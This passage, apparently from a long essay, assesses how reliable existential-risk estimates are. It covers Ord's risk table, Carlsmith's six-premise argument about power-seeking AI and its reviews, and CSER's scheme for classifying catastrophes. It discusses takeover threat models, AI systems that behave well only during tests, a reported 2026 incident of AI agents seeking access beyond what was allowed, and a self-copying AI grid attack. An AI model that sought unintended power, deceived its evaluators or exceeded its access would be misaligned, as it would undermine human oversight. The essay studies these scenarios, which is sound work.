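*Superintelligence* also concentrated on a sudden leap by one project. Developers have instead released many models, each somewhat better than the last, and several companies have stayed close in capability. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady. This has given people time to find faults and argue about rules, but the gradual pace may not last if AI research becomes fully automated.

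Nobody has built a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so nobody knows whether one would have stable goals, turn on its developers or escape them permanently. The fellows who answered "more than 25 years" in 2016 can't be proved right before 2041. Experts still disagree about the overall danger. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it at effectively zero.

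### Knowledge, freedom or luck

Bostrom knew less about machine learning than Ng did. Ng may have missed that preparation should start even if superintelligence is far off, because preparing may take even longer. Bostrom's point is sound, but a panel that included an AI researcher, an economist and a decision theorist could have worked it out, and Wiener and Good had already made much of the rest of his argument. The book therefore fails the pooled-panel test as a claim to lasting expertise, although it did raise a question that most of the specialists had not addressed.

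FHI may have had more freedom to pursue an unfashionable topic. Sandberg recalls that in the early days most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as progressing very fast. A university researcher who spent five years on superintelligence would have risked their career, whereas FHI set out to shield its staff from that pressure. This would explain why people like McAllester shared the worry without writing the book. But this freedom was limited, since FHI's small staff also felt they had to produce papers that other academics would accept.

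Luck is harder to rule out. FHI also worked on human enhancement, copying brains into software, extraterrestrial life, nanotechnology, cryptography and the automation of jobs. Suppose a group studies ten unfashionable topics, and each independently has a one in ten chance of becoming important. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a single success would not be very surprising. But FHI did not give its topics equal attention. It moved away from human enhancement after 2010, hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and made AI one of its main subjects before it was popular. That looks more like judgement than luck, though one good choice is limited evidence.

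The Future of Humanity Institute paid its researchers to think about what was coming, though they did not agree on what that was. Their freedom explains how Drexler could write his dissenting report there five years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sandberg thinks the report, written just before large language models took off, anticipated many later developments.

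## Toby Ord's estimates across all existential risks

*Superintelligence* dealt with a single danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), Bostrom's FHI colleague Toby Ord compared that danger with every other existential risk he could identify and estimated the probability of each over the next 100 years. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discussed most of the figures with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* when the book came out.

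| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
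| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** |

Ord's figures cover permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so if climate change made a collapse in 2200 unavoidable by 2100, he would count it in this century. The row for other dangers includes dystopias, nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets.

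The rows add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%, which is close to one in six. AI accounts for more than half of the sum.

Ord's best guess of one in six allows for what people will do about the risks. If humanity mostly ignored them, he would put the total at about one in three. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably take out. He expects near misses and visible advances in technology to alarm people into acting.

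### How Ord reached the numbers

Some of Ord's figures start from good data. Astronomers calculate that the chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hitting the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. They think they have found all four asteroids of that size that pass near the Earth and that none will hit it in the next 100 years, which makes the risk this century at least 100 times smaller. But comets are harder to detect, and nobody knows how well people would survive an impact, so Ord still had to add his own judgement.

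Ord's estimate for AI rests almost entirely on judgement. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later split the same question into six premises.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that leaving the numbers out would have been "almost irresponsible", because readers could not then tell whether a "serious" risk meant one in a million or something far higher. He did not think the evidence in the book would force anyone to accept his estimates. In the table's caption, he says that each figure shows the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low.

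MichaelA, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, found even this surprisingly precise. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he also points out that Ord does not specify what the AI figure covers. Ord wrote mostly about a system that seizes control, but also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power. If the 10% leaves those out, his total for AI should be higher. Other people's estimates differ by much more than a factor of three. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 10.

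In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk in February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was heading for lower emissions than the worst scenarios assumed and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. In the comments on the talk's forum version, someone who appears to be Ord suggested that "mixed" might describe climate better. Ord thought nuclear risk had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. The last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was also due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out.

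Ord called the changes in pandemic risk mixed. Scientists had developed Covid vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic and risky laboratory research continued. He also saw mixed changes in AI risk. His book had concentrated on agents that pursue their own goals, and language models are not inherently agents. He expected people to build powerful agents out of them anyway, which developers have since done, and he worried that the largest technology companies were now racing each other. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, his overall figure was still roughly one in six.

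### What the ranking is for

Ord's main claim to knowledge is that he put very different dangers on one scale. Suppose that £10 million could remove a thousandth of any risk in his table. Spending it on AI would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in 10,000, compared with one in a million for nuclear war. Work on nuclear war would have to remove more than 100 times as large a share of its risk per pound to be the better choice. It might, because the table doesn't show how easy each risk is to reduce or how many people are already working on it.

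Specialists have little reason to make this comparison. A nuclear strategist wants to prevent nuclear war whether it would kill a hundred million people or everyone. Ord found that the deflection methods asteroid experts had proposed were all for smaller asteroids, which could devastate a region and hit the Earth far more often than larger ones. None would work on an asteroid 10 kilometres across, which has 1,000 times the mass of one a kilometre across. The engineers had sensibly worked on the more likely disaster, but someone studying extinction needed to know that their methods would not prevent it.

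Specialists may also refuse to consider the question. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe how the researcher David Manheim asked experts in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen, so Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. Most ended up in reasonable agreement, and only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. None would agree to be quoted, because they thought that even discussing such events could damage their reputations. Specialists can evidently help build a common scale when asked the right questions.

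The reliability of Ord's ranking depends on how large his errors are. If each estimate is within a factor of three of the true risk, the risk from AI could be anywhere from 3% to 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1% to 10%, so pandemics could be the greater risk. Nuclear war would still rank far below both. But if his errors are as large as the disagreements between experts, the whole ranking is in doubt.

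The highest estimate in a ranking of uncertain risks also tends to be too high, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose there are ten risks, each really one in 1,000, and your estimate of each is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. You have a 98% chance of overestimating at least one, so the top of your list will nearly always show a risk of one in 100. A danger that scientists have measured well, such as asteroids, can't rise up the list this way. The risks at the top of Ord's table are among the least understood, as you would expect if the optimiser's curse had inflated them, or if new technologies really were the most dangerous.

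Anyone who set priorities from the table's rows alone would also miss great-power war, which has no row of its own because it would do its damage mainly by making other catastrophes more likely. Yet Ord estimates that it adds more than a percentage point of existential risk this century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war.

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high total can weaken the case for spending money on existential risk. In a simple version of the model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk. At one in six per century, humanity can expect about six centuries if it survives this one, counting the present century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by one in 60, which is worth a tenth of a century. At one in 10,000, the same effort raises the chance of survival by one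 in 100,000, but humanity can then expect 10,000 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Ord avoids this result because he expects the danger to pass. If the risk falls to one in 10,000 after this century, removing a tenth of today's one in six is worth about 167 centuries. The case for making existential risk an overwhelming priority therefore depends on a forecast that humanity will soon become much safer, as well as on a high estimate of the present risk.

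### Engineered pandemics as a test

Biology is a good field for comparing Ord's judgement with that of specialists, who have studied biological weapons for decades. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics more than 300 times higher than the risk from natural ones. His main reason is that someone designing a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible, whereas natural selection favours lethality only so far as it helps a pathogen spread. He also argues that as biotechnology gets cheaper, more people will be able to misuse it, and one of them may want to kill everyone.

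Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, searched Ord's chapter for an argument that leads to his estimate of one in 30 and did not find one. Ord describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad cites an expert who judged that after 20 years the programme still had no weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord also lists pathogens that escaped from laboratories and warns about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The US government commissioned a report of about a thousand pages on those experiments, and the worst case it modelled was 80 million deaths. Ord suggests that states might build a pathogen capable of killing everyone as a deterrent. Thorstad answers that nuclear weapons already deter and, unlike such a pathogen, can be aimed at a chosen target.

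Ord's example of people who wanted to destroy humanity is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 22 people with nerve agents. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Whatever its aim, it tried to make a weapon out of anthrax and failed. Thorstad also cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who concluded that a bioterrorist would probably have to use a less than ideal strain and crude equipment, and would kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios assume. Even Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who work on existential risk, published several estimates that were orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists.

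Thorstad concludes that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. A reader who checked the part of his series on expert opinion found that it relied on two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four experts convened by one of those authors. That is too few people to establish what most biosecurity experts think. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100 at about 1%, which is lower than Ord's figure but not negligible. However, extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, and 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup.

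Other readers objected that Thorstad's evidence is about the present. Amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have data on it yet. This is fair, but it only shows that the risk could be high, and Ord still has to explain why he puts it at about one in 30 rather than one in 3,000. Thorstad says that a high estimate needs strong evidence because most events have a minute chance of ending humanity, sometimes as low as 10⁻²⁰. That starting point is also a judgement, and most events don't involve a technology that people could use to design pathogens.

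Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle. Thorstad complains that he has struggled to get effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. Anyone who knew a practical way to make a pathogen that could kill everyone ought not to publish it, since someone might use it. The strongest evidence for a high estimate may therefore be too dangerous to publish. But an outsider can't distinguish a researcher who is withholding such evidence from one who has none. Governments can partly solve this by letting independent biologists examine the evidence in private.

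Ord's figure of one in 30 for engineered pandemics fails the pooled-panel test. A panel of virologists, weapons experts and historians would not have arrived at that figure, and Ord has published nothing showing that the panel would be wrong.

### How researchers arrive at such numbers

In a review first published in 2020, Beard and colleagues examined 67 claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the methods behind these claims into ten types and rated each type informally, including for accessibility, meaning how easily a small research group could use it.

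| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map how smaller failures combine | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also allow one failure to affect another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
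| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some people's answers more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

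About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI. Ord's table is also mostly one person's opinion, but he split the total into separate risks and gave reasons, which makes it easier to criticise. Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured methods more, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

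A calculation is not necessarily more reliable than an opinion. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they disagreed about the inputs.

Beard and colleagues' most damaging finding is that existential risk researchers often cited poor estimates when better ones existed. One widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Several sources cited a probability from an unpublished 2006 working paper that can no longer be found online. Researchers who claim expertise in comparing risks ought to be good at choosing between estimates. Beard and colleagues also found that many researchers did not explain their reasoning or say how uncertain they were. They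 attributed this to researchers' concern for their reputations, since an estimate looks less credible when its author admits doubt.

The risk analyst Seth Baum published a reply that largely built on the review. He observed that the easiest methods tend to give the worst results, so better estimates will generally require more resources. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of an existential catastrophe, and that analysts should start with the decision to be made.

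### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a trusted theory. Scientists can do some of both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before, and no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. That leaves only the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

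A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. A forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event is hard to distinguish from one who does the same but never goes below 1%, even though the second would overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, the two differ on only one event in 100, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

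They don't object to such forecasts as academic research or as a guide for private decisions. They are concerned about governments using them, because governments must justify burdensome restrictions to people who could reasonably reject the estimate. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would certainly burden companies and researchers. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

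The usual answer is that setting priorities already implies probabilities. Beard and colleagues say that nobody can rank research efforts, or trade one risk off against another, without quantifying the risks. Suppose the British government turns down a £100 million programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. If it values preventing each of 70 million deaths at £2 million, the programme is worth its cost as long as the risk is above about one in 140,000. By refusing, the government acts as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has estimated it.

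This answer is right about the choice, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. It also shows that a government may need only a rough estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 10% should both fund the programme, if it works as described. They may well disagree about halting AI development, which would cost far more. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. As one of their readers replied, that is also a confident claim about a subject on which they think confident claims are unjustified.

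Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. To judge a policy, a government needs to compare the risk with the policy to the risk without it. This is fairly simple for asteroids, because an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people do until they try to deflect it. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that sells, so it is unclear what doing nothing about the risk would mean. Ord had the same difficulty defining "business as usual" for his estimate of one in three. His table doesn't show how much any policy would reduce the risk, which a minister would need to know to choose between a restriction on open models and a vaccine programme.

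## Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI catastrophe

Ord reached his 10% for AI by multiplying two guesses. A year later Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, broke the question into smaller parts and gave his reasons for each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control by 2070. He wrote it for an Open Philanthropy project, but when he announced it in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described the views as his own, and as rough and unstable.

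### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It makes plans in pursuit of objectives and models the world accurately enough to predict what it could do with more power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but is not strategically aware, because it has no model of anything beyond the board.

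Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Specialists who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Machine learning researchers, hardware economists |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economists, software engineers |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | AI safety researchers |
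| 4. Some systems in use will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Computer security experts, accident investigators |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Military strategists, political scientists |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral philosophers |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

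The specialists in the table could each settle part of their premise. Machine learning researchers know the present methods best, but in a 2017 survey their forecasts for the 2060s changed greatly with the wording of the question. No profession has a track record of predicting technology 50 years ahead. On the second premise, an economist can estimate what companies would pay for a system that runs long projects. It is harder to say whether a collection of specialised programs could do the same work without broad planning, and most of Carlsmith's doubt comes from that possibility.

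The third premise is that safe systems will be harder to build than flawed ones that companies would still release. Developers select systems that behave well in training, without directly choosing or understanding the objectives that result, so Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would be safe in every conceivable situation. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters, which may be much easier to achieve. Safety researchers can judge how hard that is, but they have no special knowledge of how flawed a system a company would release to keep up with a rival.

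The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Smaller failures would probably come first, and the premise is false if people respond to them well enough to prevent damage on that scale. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back nuclear power, but he is pessimistic about international cooperation because of the record on climate change. Strategists assessing the fifth premise can draw on many wars between states, but none against an opponent that can copy itself. Carlsmith says he has not thought very much about the sixth premise. Judging it requires a prediction of what the AI systems would do with the future, as well as a philosophical argument about what makes a future good.

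Nobody specialises in the links between the premises either. A political scientist assessing the fifth premise has to imagine a world in which companies have built APS systems, found safe ones much harder to make and released unsafe ones anyway, causing a trillion dollars of damage. How that world's governments would behave depends on why they did not stop this earlier.

The result is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Raising each of the first five by a fifth, to 78%, 96%, 48%, 78% and 48%, increases the product from 5.1% to 12.8%, because the increases compound. Lowering each by a fifth gives 1.7%. Few people could say why they believe a premise is 48% likely and not 40%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

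### The published reviews

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and Carlsmith collected twelve of their reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. An economist who works on AI also wrote one but declined to publish it.

Four of the twelve reviewers were philosophers. Ben Levinstein put the overall risk at 12%, Christian Tarsney at 3.5%, David Wallace at 2% and David Thorstad at 0.00002%. Among those from computing, the machine learning researcher Neel Nanda gave 9%, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave 2%, and an anonymous academic computer scientist gave less than 0.001%. The highest figures came from people who worked on AI risk or forecasting. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave at least 77%, Daniel Kokotajlo 65% and Eli Lifland 30%. But Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI governance at FHI, gave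 only 0.4%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose training was in economics, gave 0.5%.

The median is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's own figure, but the highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Both philosophers and computing specialists disagreed widely among themselves. Twelve people chosen by a funder can't show what any profession believes, though the reviews give some idea of where people disagree. Thorstad's tiny figure comes mostly from the 0.1% he gave the third premise and the 0.5% he gave the fifth. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% would raise his total to 0.7%.

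The premises also show why two people with the same total estimate should sometimes react differently to progress in AI. Wallace and the software engineer both ended at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but he was pessimistic about what would follow. If he became certain of the first two premises, his other answers would imply a risk of about 21%. The engineer already thought APS systems 90% likely and expected people to heed early warnings, so the same certainty would raise the engineer's estimate only to about 5%.

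### The superforecasters' version

Open Philanthropy then paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, estimate the same premises. Twenty-one answered alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The two right-hand columns below show the running product of the probabilities at each row.

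| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith, running product | Superforecasters, running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

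The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology, and they thought a trillion-dollar disaster almost as likely as he did. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether people could then regain control. Carlsmith put the chance of failure at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. They also differ on the last premise. Carlsmith regards it as largely an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters.

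When Good Judgment asked forecasters directly for the overall probability, the median was 1%, five times the product of the medians for the six premises. Those two figures need not be equal, but some individuals' answers didn't match either. One forecaster with AI expertise put the overall risk at 15%, although that person's answers for the six premises multiply to 0.4%. Perhaps the forecaster forgot to assume the earlier premises when answering the later ones, or was counting other routes to catastrophe.

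AI expertise seems to have made little difference to the typical estimate. In the first round, the ten superforecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts gave a median estimate of about 0.15%. Eight of the eleven others gave a single number, and their median was about 0.35%.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower figures. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far their skill extends to questions about events decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower figures than his. But he had admitted in 2021 that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

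### Does multiplying understate the risk?

Soares (2021) argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's format pushed the estimate down. He suggests that people like to seem reasonably unsure, so they give each premise a probability near 50%. At 50% each, six premises yield 1.6% and three yield 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares noticed the effect in his own answers, getting 77% from a three-premise version of the argument and 69% from the six-premise version.

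Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability takes full account of the earlier premises being true. Suppose there is an even chance that the people in charge of AI are careless. If they are, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Before any step has happened, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying these figures gives 1.6%. The true probability is about 27%, because once several steps have happened, the people in charge are almost certainly careless, and the next step should be given a probability of nearly 90%.

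Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen, so multiplying their probabilities is right. His example was a prediction that lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He added that an argument with too few premises can hide steps that also need to be true. He thought three was about the minimum, since AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail. His three-premise version used 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He conceded that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

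Soares suggested instead listing what survival requires. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive without all three. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted in 2022 under the name So8res, Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks most possible outcomes are disastrous and only a narrow path avoids them. Estimates therefore depend heavily on which outcome a forecaster treats as needing special explanation. Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, since a world that has already let AI do a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to lose control altogether.

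### Missing routes and weak premises

Carlsmith's premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is therefore a lower bound even for power-seeking AI before 2070, though he doubts that such cases make up half the risk. He deliberately excluded catastrophes in which people misuse AI or AI does harm without seeking power. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to between 35% and 40% when he counted every kind of AI catastrophe. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can give readers a false sense of security unless the author also estimates the wider risk.

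Another author might have chosen different premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) follows the same argument but adds the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which would let them behave well only during tests. Carlsmith discusses deception under his third premise but doesn't give it a separate probability.

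The evidence for some premises is also thin. In his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel traced much of the case for the third premise to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objected that a toddler or a toad would also get more of what it wants if it controlled humanity's resources, but this doesn't show that it would try to take them. Some researchers have offered mathematical theorems to show that AI systems would tend to seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges that he thinks many of these theorems face. Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks this claim may not help much in predicting what AI systems will do.

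Carlsmith has since refined this part of the argument in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where he observes that classic accounts of the danger rely heavily on AI systems being able to take over very easily, in many different ways. A system that might fail has more to lose by trying, so it is harder to predict whether it will try.

### Evidence since 2021, and who does this best

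Events have mostly provided evidence about the early premises. Companies now build and sell AI agents that carry out long projects, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is done by AI make a 10% chance of APS systems by 2070 look too low. But even if the first two premises were certain, the product of Carlsmith's original probabilities would rise only to about 10%.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on the third and fourth premises. It is some evidence that developers struggle to stop AI agents from seeking access they were not meant to have, but the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. The incident provides little evidence about the fifth premise, because OpenAI's agents were far weaker than the systems Carlsmith has in mind.

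People also disagree about which evidence matters. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were sceptical. The questions most informative to the worried group were mainly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies or show harmful power-seeking. An incident like the one at Hugging Face might therefore move the sceptics more than the worried group.

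Carlsmith's main contribution was to choose the premises and connect them, which let reviewers find exactly where they disagreed. The pooled panel of specialists could answer most of the six questions better than he could, and could work without him once he had published them.

Carlsmith told Soares that dividing an argument well takes "a kind of discriminating taste". If some people have more of this taste than others, the difference should be measurable. Several authors could each divide the same questions about the next few years into premises, and forecasters could estimate the answers from each version. If one author's versions led to accurate forecasts most often, that would be evidence of the skill. Neither Carlsmith nor his critics has produced such a comparison, so an outsider has no track record to help choose between Carlsmith's estimate of 5% and Soares's of 77%.

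## Cambridge's study of interacting risks and the dispute over method

Carlsmith uses six premises to trace one danger step by step to a single disaster. Many researchers at CSER, especially those in the systems-oriented wave, instead expect catastrophes to come from several failures at once. For example, a drought that might do little lasting harm to a peaceful country with full granaries could start a famine in a country at war, especially if its neighbours ban grain exports in response.

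In disaster researchers' terms, the drought is the hazard, the people living in the dry region are exposed to it, and the war makes them vulnerable. The export ban is a response that makes things worse. CSER's distinctive claim is to know how hazards, vulnerabilities and bad responses combine. Its researchers need specialists to learn this, because nobody is an expert on drought, grain markets and civil war together. FHI's best-known results, by contrast, were mathematical or philosophical arguments that a few people could work out by themselves.

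### Sorting catastrophes by what fails

Most lists of catastrophic risks sort them by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues at CSER, instead classifies each catastrophe by the critical systems that fail, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the reasons people don't prevent or contain it. For example, a large asteroid could hit the Earth because nobody has the technology to deflect it, and dust from the impact could spread through the atmosphere, block sunlight and cause the food system to fail.

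A critical system is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Avin and colleagues count everything from human cells and organs to ecosystems, food supply and health services as critical systems. Failures can spread through air and water, through human-made networks such as airlines, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. Failures of prevention range from one person's short-term thinking to conflict between governments. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for instance, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

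Avin and colleagues list weaponised AI among their eight example scenarios, and separately describe how a cyberattack could shut down power plants and health services. Suppose a government at war releases an AI system designed to disable its enemy's electricity grid, and the system spreads to other countries. The scheme would divide this scenario as follows.

| Part of the scheme | What happens in the scenario | Specialists who could help |
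|---|---|---|
| Critical systems | Electricity fails, followed by water, hospitals and food distribution | Grid engineers, public health researchers, food supply experts |
| Global spread | The AI system copies itself through software that grid operators in many countries share | Computer security researchers |
| Failures of prevention | Operators postpone repairs, regulators protect the industry, and rival governments keep software flaws secret | Psychologists, lawyers, political scientists |

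An AI safety researcher would probably focus on keeping the system under control. The table also lists ways to protect people if that fails, such as making sure staff can run the water pumps by hand. This would help just as much if a solar storm or a faulty software update disabled the grid.

Avin and colleagues make a similar point about food. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all darken the sky, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. If it halved the existential risk from all three, it would lower the total risk by about one in 1,800 on Ord's figures, whereas eliminating only the supervolcano risk would lower it by one in 10,000. Someone who studied only volcanoes could easily undervalue the research on food.

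Avin and colleagues also wanted officials to use the scheme as an index of which disciplines to "have at the table" when a new danger appears. The pooled-panel test assumes that somebody has already chosen the right specialists, so it can't show whether CSER's researchers are unusually good at choosing them. Evidence of that skill would have to come from using the scheme. The plan was for experts to write short summaries of the relevant evidence in their own fields, and for editors to combine them and keep them up to date. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, judged that such schemes had been little used so far. Avin and colleagues' 2024 reprint describes the scheme as a framework for much of CSER's research, but its use by the institute that devised it is weak evidence that it helps anyone else. The scheme also gives no probabilities, so it can't show how likely the attack on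 the grid is.

### Climate change as a test

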